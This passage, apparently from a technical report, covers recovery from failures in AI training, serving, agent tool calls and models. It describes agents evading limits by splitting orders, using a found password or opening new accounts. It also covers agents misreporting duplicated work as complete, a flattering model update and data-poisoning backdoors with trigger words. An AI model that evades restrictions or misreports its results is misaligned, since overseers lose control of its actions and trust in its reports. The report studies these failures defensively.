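Researchers disagree about how often to save checkpoints when errors are detected late, as silent data corruption often is. Saxena and colleagues say that if detection takes longer than the usual best interval, the interval should be raised to just above the detection delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) holds that Young's formula remains valid whatever the delay. The older paper has the better argument, because Saxena and colleagues count the delay only in whole checkpoint intervals, so a delay slightly shorter than one interval adds no loss in their formula. A run actually loses all the work it does between the error and its detection,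 however often it saves, so the delay adds the same loss to every choice of interval. Late detection does, however, require keeping more old checkpoints. An operator who saves one every 19 minutes would need to store more than 500 to be able to go back a week.

### What Meta reported

Meta reported more than 90% effective training time for Llama 3, so it lost less than 10%. With one-minute checkpoints and ten-minute restarts, it would have lost about 16%, so at least one must have been faster. Meta had shortened both its checkpoints and its startup. The run stopped 466 times in 54 days, including 47 planned interruptions such as firmware upgrades. A 10% loss would allow an average of about 17 minutes per stop for saving, restarting and repeated work. If each checkpoint held up training for only five seconds, the best interval between checkpoints would be under six minutes. Saving and repeated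 work would then take about six minutes per stop, leaving 11 for the restart.

GPU faults caused 268 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, or 64%. The report puts the share at 58.7%, apparently because it lists 148 interruptions as 30.1% of the total when they make up 35.3%. ByteDance's engineers later cited a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that is the interval between interruptions of every kind, including planned ones. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems occurred about every four hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

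### Copies in memory and machines in reserve

According to the formula, a run loses less time when its checkpoints are faster to save. The fastest are kept in memory, because a GPU can copy its data to the main memory of its own computer much faster than it can write to remote storage. If that computer fails, the copy is lost, so another machine has to hold a second one.

ByteRobust sends these second copies when the network would otherwise be idle. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, saving after every training step held up the run for 0.01 to 0.04 seconds, compared with 7 to 13 seconds for a conventional checkpoint, and slowed training by less than 0.9%. The system also keeps the two copies in different groups of machines, because removing a whole group as a precaution could otherwise discard both.

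Operators still need slower storage for larger failures. *TierCheck* (2026) measured how long it took to fetch a checkpoint for models with 20 billion weights. Fetching took about 5 seconds from the machine's own memory after a software failure, and about 10 seconds from another machine's memory after a machine failed. When a whole rack failed, the system tried both of these sources before turning to a third level of storage, and the fetch took 18 to 20 seconds.

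When training of the first Gemini models was interrupted, Google recovered from an intact copy of the model in memory instead of from stored checkpoints. According to *Gemini* (2023), this raised goodput from 85% to 97% in the largest run. Goodput is the rate of useful progress as a share of the rate without interruptions.

Spare machines shorten the replacement step. ByteRobust keeps some machines switched on, tested and loaded with the software. It keeps enough spares to cover the simultaneous failures expected 99% of the time, which meant 4 spares for 1,024 machines. If an average of one machine a day fails and failures are independent, 4 spares are enough on 99.6% of days. They are not enough for a common-cause failure, such as a network switch fault that takes out 32 machines together. ByteDance included that case in its tests at an assumed probability of 1%, and spares still made restarts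 about 11 times faster on average than requeuing the whole job.

Some delay remains even with checkpoints in memory and a spare already initialised. *Leto* (2026) reports 88 seconds on 64 GPUs with both protections, of which starting up and loading took 35 seconds and repeating lost work took 53.

### Continuing with fewer processors

In elastic training, the run continues without the failed part and adds it back after repair. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes this for a run across several groups of 8,960 TPUs, Google's AI processors, in more than one data centre. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each time, the system dropped the affected slice of processors and reorganised the rest, which took tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more to wait for replacements. The run then continued at about 97% of its normal speed while the slice was being restored.

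The processors were computing for 93.4% of the run. About half of the remaining time went on these reorganisations and half on rare cases when a reorganisation failed. About 4.5% of the computed steps repeated earlier ones, mostly because engineers had gone back to fix problems with the model, so only about 89% of the run went into new steps.

Salpekar and colleagues tested a similar idea on 98,000 GPUs, divided into 12 replicas that each held a complete copy of the model on 8,192 GPUs. When one replica fails, the other 11 continue. To rejoin, the failed replica downloads the weights as they stood after, say, step 99 while the others compute step 100. It then contributes a gradient of zero to the sum. If the others' gradients move a weight from 2.00 to 2.01, the returning replica applies the same update to its own 2.00. All 12 replicas then have the same weights, and the other 11 don't have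 to wait for the returning one to repeat old steps.

The paper claims that this raises effective training time from 44% to 80%, but both figures are calculated by assuming a failure every 18 minutes. An ordinary restart takes 10 minutes, which leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. The 80% figure assumes that the new method stalls the run for only three minutes per failure. In the only full-scale test, the run stalled for about three minutes when a replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined, which would give 72%. The engineers later fixed two causes of delay but had not yet repeated the test.

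The assumed failure rate matters even more. Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, the same rate on 98,000 GPUs would mean a failure every 51 minutes, and about 80% of the time would be productive with ordinary restarts. A cluster spread over four buildings may well be less reliable, but a failure rate per server almost three times as high would need an explanation. But the 44% leaves out the work that an ordinary restart repeats, so the new method's advantage could be larger than the paper claims.

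Losing a replica also leaves some steps with less data than others, which might harm the model. In smaller experiments on 256 GPUs, removing up to three replicas at once made the loss fluctuate but caused no lasting difference.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, relaxes synchronization further. Several "learners" each train their own copy of the model, and a central program merges their weights piece by piece as soon as enough learners have sent theirs, so a slow or broken learner doesn't hold up the others. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year, or one failure every 13 seconds, elastic training with a single learner achieved a goodput of 40%, while 16 learners achieved 86%. The copies no longer hold identical weights, though the paper reports comparable model quality. The real experiments used only thousands of chips,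 and the simulated failure rate per chip was several times the rate of interruptions in the Llama 3 run.

Elastic methods also help with planned changes. *LiveR* (2026) changed the number of GPUs in a 32-GPU job 47 times in a day, copying data between running GPUs in the background. The pauses totaled 7 minutes, compared with more than 130 for conventional restarts. A sudden crash is harder to handle because the failed GPU can no longer send its data.

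### How much time the newest systems keep

| Run | Processors | Productive share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | About 16,000 | Over 90% |
| Meta's later job, in Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | 95% to 97% |
| ByteDance's three-month run with ByteRobust | 9,600 | Up to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 | 93.4%, or about 89% without repeated steps |
| Reflection's Beam | 6,144 | 77.0% |

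These shares are not strictly comparable. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) treats Gemini 2.5's 93% and the first Gemini's 97% as similar measures, and notes that the earlier run was smaller. ByteDance counts time spent on productive training, so a run that restarts quickly but then trains slowly would still have a high share.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from the company Reflection, lists 103 recoveries in 21.9 days, with a median of 9.7 minutes until the first new training step. At that rate, the recoveries would have taken up only about 3% of the run. But training regained its full speed slowly, so a typical restart set the run back about an hour. If all 103 did, they account for about 20% of the run, most of the missing 23%. An operator who measured only the time to the first step would have missed most of the loss.

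Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, needs its own recovery methods because some processors generate the attempts while others update the weights. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) tested one such method on 128 GPUs with a fault every ten steps. Restarts took up less than 5% of the time, compared with 20% under ByteRobust. Few real runs would fail that often, so the difference in practice should be smaller.

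### What a failed inference server loses

After a failure, an inference server, which runs a finished model for users, can reload the model's weights because they don't change, but it has no other copy of its work on unfinished requests unless someone has arranged one. To produce each new token (a word or part of a word), a language model uses numbers it computed for all the earlier tokens. The server stores these numbers in GPU memory, in the KV cache (short for "keys and values"). For each token, a model with 80 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer needs about 0.33 megabytes, so a document of 100,000 tokens takes up about 33 gigabytes.

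The simplest way to recover is to send the text to a working server and recompute the cache. If that server processes 10,000 tokens a second, rebuilding takes 10 seconds for the long document and a tenth of a second for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. The alternative is to keep a backup of the cache elsewhere and copy it to the working server. At 50 gigabytes a second, copying the 33 gigabytes would take less than a second.

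Backups take time and memory even when nothing fails. *GhostServe* (2026) explains that writing the full cache to the computer's main memory or disk delays prompt processing, and that main memory may already hold the caches of paused requests. The location of the backups also affects how work is shared after a failure. *LUMEN* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which each server's backups go to one fixed neighbour. If one of eight equally busy servers fails, that neighbour may have to do twice its normal work, whereas spreading the failed server's requests over all seven survivors would add only a seventh to each one's work.

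*Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) argues that when a server fails, losing the capacity to serve new requests matters more than losing the unfinished ones. A replacement server takes several minutes to start, and operators often keep spare GPUs running so that the remaining servers aren't overloaded in the meantime. The argument is convincing for short conversations, but an interruption loses more work when an agent has spent an hour on a long document.

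Dynamo, the serving system in that paper, shortens the startup by separating the contents of GPU memory from the program that uses them. If the program crashes but the GPU is healthy, a new copy of the program can reuse the weights already in memory. This should cover many failures, since a Microsoft study that *GhostServe* cites traced about 60% of 156 severe incidents to the serving software. However, the study's examples include errors in the KV cache, and restoring a damaged cache would bring the error back, so recomputing the cache from the text is safer, though slower.

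When a GPU fails, its share of the model's weights is lost. *FailSafe* (2025) keeps the model running on the remaining GPUs, even if there is an irregular number of them, such as seven. It restores the cache from a backup and loads only the weights that those GPUs need. The paper reports that this makes recovery 183 times faster than standard methods, which would cut a three-minute interruption to about a second.

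## Recovering when an AI agent's tools or actions fail

If an inference server breaks down halfway through an answer, another server can do the work again, because nothing outside the system has changed. An AI agent is harder to restart, because its actions change records that belong to other people. Suppose the foundry's buying agent reads the correct stock this time, finds 14 tonnes of steel and sends the supplier an order for 26 more. The connection drops before a reply arrives. There are three possibilities:

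- The order never reached the supplier.
- The supplier accepted the order, but the confirmation got lost.
- The order is waiting in a queue and will go through in two minutes.

The agent sees the same timeout in each case. If it orders again, the foundry may receive 52 tonnes. If it assumes the order went through, the foundry may run out of steel. Even an error code from a web service does not prove that nothing happened, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. A server can store an order and then crash while preparing its reply.

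Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe the further mistake of undoing an action that may not have happened. An agent that requests a refund without knowing whether its payment went through may get back money it never paid. Waiting avoids all these mistakes but leaves the task unfinished. Databases that lose contact with each other face the same uncertainty, but they resolve it with a shared recovery procedure once the connection returns. An outside company's tool runs no such procedure, so the agent stays uncertain unless the tool offers a way to check whether the action happened.

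### Records, identifiers, idempotency and reconciliation

Engineers developed remedies for lost replies long before language models existed. Four of them build on one another:

1. A durable record of intended actions. Before sending the order, the software that runs the agent writes "order 26 tonnes, in progress" to disk. If the computer then crashes, the restarted agent can see that an order may already exist. Without the record, it would find low stock and no sign of an order, and would order again.
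2. A stable identifier. The software gives the order a number, say 4471, and every attempt to place that order carries the same number. Next month's order gets a new one.
3. Idempotency. A request is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The supplier keeps a list of the numbers it has processed, and when 4471 arrives again, it returns the original confirmation without creating a second order.
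4. Reconciliation. After a crash or a timeout, the software asks the supplier whether order 4471 exists and corrects its own record. If the supplier can't tell, the record stays open until somebody looks into it.

Some actions are naturally idempotent. Setting the minimum stock to 40 tonnes twice, for example, has the same result as setting it once. Other actions, such as ordering 26 tonnes, are safe to repeat only if the supplier cooperates by detecting repeated requests. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* explains that a record on the agent's side cannot make up for a receiver that doesn't recognise duplicates.

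Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured what these remedies contribute by replaying 96 recorded language-model responses, each proposing an action on a small test system that stored alerts, support tickets and case files. Xu injected ten kinds of fault, such as a crash just after the system had carried out an action, and separately logged what actually happened. The full design combined all four remedies with a permission check and a tamper-evident record of evidence. In 200 cases involving crashes after an action or repeated requests, the full design never repeated an action, while each of three simpler designs repeated one in 117 cases.

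Xu also tested the design with parts removed. Without reconciliation, idempotency still prevented repeated actions, but in all 100 known cases where the crash came after the action, the system couldn't determine whether the action had taken place. Without the durable record, the system also repeated no actions, but it recovered in only 200 of 300 cases, compared with all 300 for the full design.

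On the Linux machine, the full design handled 42 actions per second, compared with 319 for the unprotected one. On the Windows machine, it added about 0.09 seconds to the median time per action. The slowdown would probably matter less in practice, because the tests ran without a language model, which often takes seconds to choose an action. A more serious drawback is that the full design doesn't mark an action as complete until it has saved evidence of the action. When Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

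The paper is a single-author preprint that had not been peer reviewed. Xu built both the test system and the designs, and the 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems all reuse the same 24 cases. The figure of 117 in 200 depends on which actions Xu chose, so the comparison between designs is more informative than the rate. In a later series with lost or delayed replies, the simpler designs repeated every alert and ticket update but no change of case status, because the test system rejected any change from a status the case had already left.

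### When checking first is not enough

A careful agent might manage without identifiers by checking the supplier's list of orders before ordering again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work. When an action had gone through but the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of runs.

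Checking whether an action took effect before retrying it fails if the original request is still on its way. For example, an agent checks the order list after 20 seconds, finds nothing and orders again, but the first order also goes through after 90 seconds. In such cases, the six strongest models duplicated the action 56% of the time. Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem in general. Until a very late request arrives, the agent cannot distinguish it from one that is lost for good. The agent must eventually resend a lost request to finish the task, so it will also resend one that is merely very late.

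Waiting could work if the agent knew the longest possible delay. When every late request went through after 90 seconds, a rule of waiting 120 seconds before checking produced exactly one action in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs, and the average task took 50 minutes. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute on their own initiative before trying again still duplicated the action. Nearly all of them were using services whose lists update late, and they counted that lag from the moment of the error, although the request had not yet gone through.

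Identifiers worked much better. At first, only the billing service and one social media platform accepted a key, which is an identifier that lets the receiver recognise a repeat. Li then let every service accept keys for actions that weren't already idempotent, and changed nothing else. These are the shares of runs with a duplicate, averaged over four models:

| What happened to the request | Few services accept keys | All services accept keys |
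|---|---|---|
| It went through, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| It went through, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| It went through late | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch went through | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

In the last row, the agent receives an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check anything, and only a key sent in advance can help. When the services accepted keys, the agents attached them in 98% of runs. Among late requests, the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or created a new key for the second. Software that assigned one key to each intended action could prevent both mistakes. Software that retried automatically without telling the agent cut the share of runs with exactly one action from 72% to 50%.

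The agents' reports were a poor guide to their mistakes, since in 90% of the runs with a duplicate they said they had completed the task. Duplicates occurred in 13% of runs on services without a list to check, compared with 28% or more on services with one, because agents without a list usually asked a person. In Li's tests, that person was a simulated operator who always knew the truth, which a real one may not. All these percentages come from runs in which Li had caused a fault, so they don't show how often agents place duplicate orders in ordinary use.

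### What tools declare and what nobody can undo

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for tool calls. MCP has a standard way to mark a tool's calls as safe to repeat, but no standard field for a key, for looking up what happened to a request, or for undoing an action. Individual tools can still provide these, but developers then have to learn how each tool does it. An experimental MCP feature gives the agent a reference number for checking a task's progress. Trofimov and Novikov note that this number can get lost too, so the feature only moves the uncertainty one step earlier.

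The declarations of 98,291 tools were collected in July 2026 without any tool being called. About a quarter of the tools declared nothing. One publisher, which fills in every field, accounted for 45% of the tools, and among the rest 47% declared nothing. Some of the tools that declared nothing may well recognise duplicates internally, but an agent that relies on the declarations cannot take advantage of this.

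Identifiers also don't help when every call succeeds but the combined result is wrong. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings go through, which puts the total €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. It could have avoided the loss by checking both prices before booking. Even a successful cancellation may come too late. If the foundry withdraws its order after the supplier has cut the steel to size, removing the order from the records doesn't undo the cutting.

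*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds actions back until it is clear which ones belong together and no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. This prevents irreversible actions from running too early, provided that somebody has correctly labelled them as irreversible. It cannot guarantee that several irreversible actions happen together. If the computer crashes after sending the first of two irreversible orders, the foundry receives only that one. Only the tools could prevent this, for example by letting the agent prepare both orders and then confirm them.

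### Tools that stay broken

In the cases described so far, the tools worked and only the messages failed. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with faulty tools. It uses MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and can delay, drop, falsify or replace the tools' responses. To choose a realistic mix of faults, the researchers had a language model sort 57,240 discussion threads from public software projects that offer MCP tools. Most threads did not describe a failure, and the mix is based on the 13,824 that described one clearly enough.

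The experiment had 1,350 runs, covering 25 tasks, two models, three agent frameworks and three conditions, with three repetitions each. A language model scored the results. With faults, the average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Few runs crashed or timed out, and agents typically finished but gave much worse answers. When only cases that finished both with and without faults were compared, the score still fell by 57%.

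The 120-billion-weight model tolerated the faults no better than the 20-billion-weight one. It finished 91.1% of the runs that had faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, and kept about the same share of its normal score. The margin of error is wide enough that either model could be moderately better. Both models belong to one family, so the paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is broader than its evidence. The stronger models Li tested did handle lost confirmations much better than the weaker ones, although those models differed in more than size.

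The faults were also unusually persistent, with about 91% of the mix permanent. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that people are more likely to report faults that persist, so they treat the mix as a stress test. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent, so the experiment shows how agents manage without a tool but gives almost no evidence about whether they retry sensibly. In some tasks, no other tool may have offered the same information, which would have made full marks impossible. The scoring was also sometimes lenient. One agent converted units from memory without calling a tool and got 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

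The choice of framework may matter more than the model's size, but the evidence is weak. Agents built with LangChain, a popular framework, kept more of their score under faults than the others, but only one of the two differences was statistically significant, and only barely. One of the weaker frameworks also called its tools far more often, so it encountered more faults. Li found that the software around the model made almost no difference to duplicate actions. These results are compatible, since a framework could affect how an agent handles a failed tool without affecting whether it places an order twice.

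Temporary faults are easier to deal with. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) ran 1,280 tests with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on tasks such as booking flights and handling support tickets. Agents that simply alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%), while agents that also wrote reflections on their mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Gupta suggests that the simpler agents did better because they retried more simply, but with so few faults the difference could be chance. Rate limits did the most damage, with agents completing 75 of 80 tasks under them and 79 of 80 when the only faults were timeouts, but this difference could also be chance.

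The benchmark also makes retrying look safer than it is. When its fault injector produces a timeout, it returns the error without running the tool, so a retry can never duplicate an action. An agent that always retried immediately would do well on the benchmark but might place the same steel order twice with a real supplier.

### Faulty messages and faulty members

When several agents share a task, a damaged message can do more harm than a missing one. If the planning agent sends "order 26 tonnes, but pay no more than €900 a tonne" and only the first half arrives, the buying agent receives a readable instruction with no sign that the price limit is missing.

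Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected such faults in a study of more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. In the main experiment, a fault took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent at the time of the fault. The silent share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, and zero when the final handover of results never arrived or missed its deadline, because the workflow detected the gap.

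The arrangement of the agents made a large difference. In the "flat" arrangement, 53.0% of runs with a fault still succeeded, compared with 3.3% when the agents worked in sequence and 3.2% when a supervisor directed a worker. The flat arrangement also sent the worker's results directly to the agent making the final decision, by an extra route. Five of the six kinds of fault affected the message that this route duplicated, so the experiment heavily favoured the flat arrangement. When a message was lost at an earlier stage, the flat arrangement was less than one percentage point better. About half of its remaining failures were silent.

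*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) seems to contradict this. It reports that accuracy fell by about 5.5% in a hierarchy with faulty members, compared with 10.5% in a flat team and 23.7% in a chain. But the agent at the top of that hierarchy could compare several members' answers to the same question, whereas the supervisor in the 2026 study received one worker's results. In both experiments, the teams that did best had a second source for the information that went wrong.

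The right repair depends on what failed. Zhou and colleagues tried two kinds of protection on 106 failed runs. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates rescued 72 of them. Checking messages for the required evidence, and fetching it again if it was missing, rescued only the other 34. Fetching the evidence again stopped working when the same fault also corrupted the new copy. In a separate comparison, replacing the language model recovered at most 4.5% of failures, while switching to the flat arrangement recovered 19% to 27%.

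Delaying one message can also slow down a whole team of agents. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed a single message by one second in ChatDev, a system in which agents write software together. The runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was under 7 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. Some of the extra time may be unrelated to the delay, because ChatDev's agents work through the same task differently each time. In a simple team of two agents, the same delay added about 1.3 seconds.

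### Telling a fault from a restriction

Suppose the foundry requires a manager's approval for any order above €20,000. At €900 a tonne, 26 tonnes cost €23,400, so the ordering tool rejects the request. An agent that treats the rejection as one more obstacle might place two orders of 13 tonnes, each for €11,700. The foundry would get its steel on time, but no manager would have approved the purchase.

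Working around a broken tool can be a form of recovery, but working around a limit that somebody set on purpose is not, however well the task turns out. The agent may have trouble telling the two apart, because both can appear as a failed call. Even among faults, failed calls that look alike can need different repairs, as *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out. With restrictions, the wrong diagnosis can also lead the agent to do something that nobody has authorised:

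| What stops the agent | Recovery | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's ordering tool is down | Order from another approved supplier | Order from a supplier that the foundry has not approved |
| The order exceeds the spending limit | Ask the manager | Split the order |
| The agent's login has expired | Ask for a new one | Use a colleague's password found in a file |
| The service reports too many requests | Wait as long as the message requires | Open a second account |

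A permission check in the surrounding software is safer than relying on the agent to make this distinction. In 100 of Xu's trials, the permission for an action was invalid or out of date. The unprotected design carried out all 100 actions, while every design that checked permissions before sending a request carried out none. The simplest of these was no slower than the unprotected design. The trials replayed fixed requests, so they did not test what an agent would try after a refusal. Checking each order separately would also let both 13-tonne orders through, unless the foundry applied its limit to the total over a day or a week.

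Recovery tests can encourage agents to evade restrictions if they score only whether the agent finished the task. *ReliabilityBench* includes a "hard" rate limit in its list of faults, gives account suspension as the real-world source, and notes that the agent cannot recover from it by retrying. If a test included a suspension, an agent that opened a new account could finish the task and score higher than one that stopped and reported the problem. A fair test would include obstacles that the agent is supposed to respect, and count stopping at them as a success.

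An agent can't always tell whether an obstacle is a fault or a restriction. A website that doesn't load may be down, or the company's firewall may be blocking it. Retrying the same address once is harmless in either case, but looking for another route to the site could bypass the firewall. When the cause is unclear, the agent should assume that access is restricted and ask, even though it will sometimes wait for permission it already had.

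## Restoring and adapting the model itself

An agent that retries an order or asks a manager for approval still runs on the same language model as before. When the model itself performs badly, its owners can restore an earlier version or adapt the current one to new conditions. Restoring is right if the model got worse while its task stayed the same. Adapting is right if the task or the inputs changed, because earlier versions would then make the same mistakes. In the casting factory, a falling catch rate could call for either:

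| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| A bit flipped in the stored weights | Restore: reload a clean copy |
| A new release of the network finds fewer cracks | Restore: go back to the previous release |
| Someone planted false labels in the training data | Restore: remove their influence |
| New lamps give a permanently different light | Adapt: train on photographs taken under the new lamps |
| The customer stops accepting hairline marks | Adapt: train on new labels |

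Some cases need both restoration and adaptation. If a bit flips in a network that has learned from inspectors' verdicts for a month, reloading the original weights removes the damage but also the month's learning. If nobody knows what caused the problem, it may be best to do neither yet. Moskalenko and colleagues' collection of design heuristics includes moving to a "neutral" state, which prevents further damage until someone has diagnosed the problem. In the factory, that would mean inspecting by hand.

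### Returning to an earlier version

Reloading the weights fully repairs a model if a clean copy exists, but an attacker may have altered the backup too, or a device may have no room for one. *Detection and Recovery Against Deep Neural Network Fault Injection Attacks* (2024) describes how to repair the damaged network in such cases by briefly retraining it on ordinary images. In one test, tampering with a layer of about 37,000 weights cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. Six passes through unlabelled images restored accuracy to 88.7%, and seven passes with labels restored it to 88.9%. When the attacked layers held about 590,000 weights, accuracy recovered only to about 80% without labels and 81% with them.

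To roll back a release reliably, engineers need to store the weights, the software that prepares the inputs and the decision thresholds together as one version. Suppose the old network expects brightness values from 0 to 255, but the new release includes software that converts them to values from 0 to 1. If engineers restore only the old weights, the network will receive every photograph as almost black.

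Companies often try a new release on a small share of the work first, so that a rollback affects few users. This is slow when the important cases are rare. If a factory makes 600 castings an hour, 2% of them are defective, and the new network processes 5% of the total, it receives a defective casting only every 100 minutes and needs more than three days to receive 50. The factory would learn faster by running both versions on every photograph and having inspectors examine the castings on which they disagree.

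A rollback also cannot start until someone recognises the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering. The company began rolling the update back three days later and took about 24 hours to finish. Its automated tests and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

### Removing poisoned data

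Restoring an earlier version of the model doesn't help if the poisoned data was present from the start of training. The most reliable fix is to retrain from scratch without the poisoned examples, but for a large model this may take nearly as much compute as the original training. Machine unlearning is meant to adjust the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on those examples.

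Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. None removed every kind of poison from the image classifier and small language model in the study.

The results depended heavily on what the attacker wanted. One attack aimed to lower accuracy in general, by poisoning 1,250 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images:

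| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned | 69.6% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% |
| Training continued on clean images only | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a "student" copy from the old model | 84.2% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.3% |
| Training steps on the poison reversed | 10.0% |

Continuing to train on clean images almost repaired this damage, while two of the more specialised methods left the model worse than it was after the poisoning. According to the paper's text, SCRUB failed completely against this attack, but the paper's own figures contradict this. Continued training typically failed, however, against targeted attacks, which make a model misclassify only particular inputs. The attack on the language model used a trigger word, such as "Disney" in a film review.

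Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than clean ones do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows. They also move the weights in directions that clean examples barely affect. Suppose an attacker puts a yellow sticker on some cracked castings and labels the photographs "sound". In the simplest kind of network, each training step changes a weight in proportion to

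error × input

A clean photograph has no yellow in that corner, so the input is 0 and training doesn't change the weight that detects the sticker. Even after a year of training on clean photographs, the sticker would still make the model accept a cracked casting.

Model owners rarely know every poisoned example, and without that knowledge even retraining can fail. According to *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, when an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, retraining did not remove the harm even when 80% of the manipulated examples were identified and excluded. In a dataset of 50,000 images, that would leave 100 poisoned ones. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing unlearning methods also deteriorate quickly when the identified share drops below 80%.

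Unlearning can still outperform retraining here because it can use the known examples to find the weights responsible. Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens weights that matter much more for the identified examples than for the rest. In the tests for *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a simple backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified, but it can also weaken useful weights. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Pawelczyk and colleagues included the same dampening method among the eight they tested, so its success against a simple backdoor does not carry over to every attack. *MUBox* (2025) also reports that success varies with the type and setting of the attack.

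Tests can also overestimate how much a method has removed. Most of the eight methods did well on a common test that uses a model's loss to guess whether an example was in its training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues then added faint random noise to some training images and found traces of that noise in the finished model, which showed that the images still influenced it. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that even without any poison, slightly altered inputs can reveal differences between an unlearned model and a retrained one. An owner who has the resources to retrain should therefore still do so. If the poison arrived on a known date, retraining can start from a clean checkpoint saved before then.

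### What each method of adaptation needs

Methods of adaptation differ in what they change and in how much they have to learn about the right answers:

| Method | What changes | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All the weights | Many labelled examples from the new conditions |
| Continual learning | All or some weights, in small steps | A steady supply of labels |
| Test-time adaptation | Often only a few scaling factors | None beyond the inputs themselves |
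| Meta-learning | The starting weights beforehand, some weights afterwards | Labelled practice tasks, then a few new labels |
| In-context learning | No weights | Examples or instructions in the prompt |

Retraining on new labels is the most dependable method when there is time to collect them, but the old labels need checking too. If the lamps have changed, the old photographs are still labelled correctly and belong in the new training set. But if the customer has stopped accepting hairline marks, some old labels are now wrong. If the training set kept 1,000 old photographs of hairline marks labelled "sound" and added 100 new ones labelled "defective", the network would learn that such castings are sound 91% of the time.

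In continual learning, the model keeps training as labels arrive. Its main weakness is the tendency to forget earlier material, known as catastrophic forgetting. After a winter of dark photographs, the inspection network may do badly on bright ones in spring. Engineers can mix some old examples into each round of training. If they may not keep the old data, they can make important weights harder to change, as James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, by minimising

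loss on new data + λ × sum over weights of F × (new weight − old weight)²

Here F measures how much the old task depends on a weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the total if F is 100 but only 0.01 if F is 1, so the network learns mostly through weights that the old task hardly uses. If the penalty is too large, the network can't learn the new task. Engineers can also freeze the original weights and train only small added parts, which they can remove if the adaptation goes wrong.

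*Preparing for Black Swans* (2024) describes in-context learning as a recent form of adaptation that needs no weight updates while the model is in use. The foundry could tell its buying agent in the prompt that a supplier has changed its delivery times. Deleting this information from the prompt undoes the adaptation, but the adaptation is also lost if a later session's prompt omits the information.

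Labels from people can still make a learning system less accurate when the system's own decisions determine which cases people see. Suppose the factory labels a casting sound whenever the network accepts it, then retrains the network on these labels. The network misses 2% of defective castings, so those enter the next training set labeled as sound. If each new version repeats the previous version's misses and also misses 2% of the remaining defective castings, the network will miss about 20% of defective castings after ten rounds of retraining. The labels for accepted castings would match the network's decisions in every round, so they wouldn't reveal the growing error. Sending a random sample of accepted castings to inspectors would break this loop.

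### Learning from unlabelled inputs, and slow collapse

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to new data without waiting for labels. The mildest form changes only the network's normalisation layers, which subtract the average from the numbers passing through and divide by their spread. If the input photographs become darker, the software recomputes these averages from the latest batch, so that dark photographs again produce values in the usual range.

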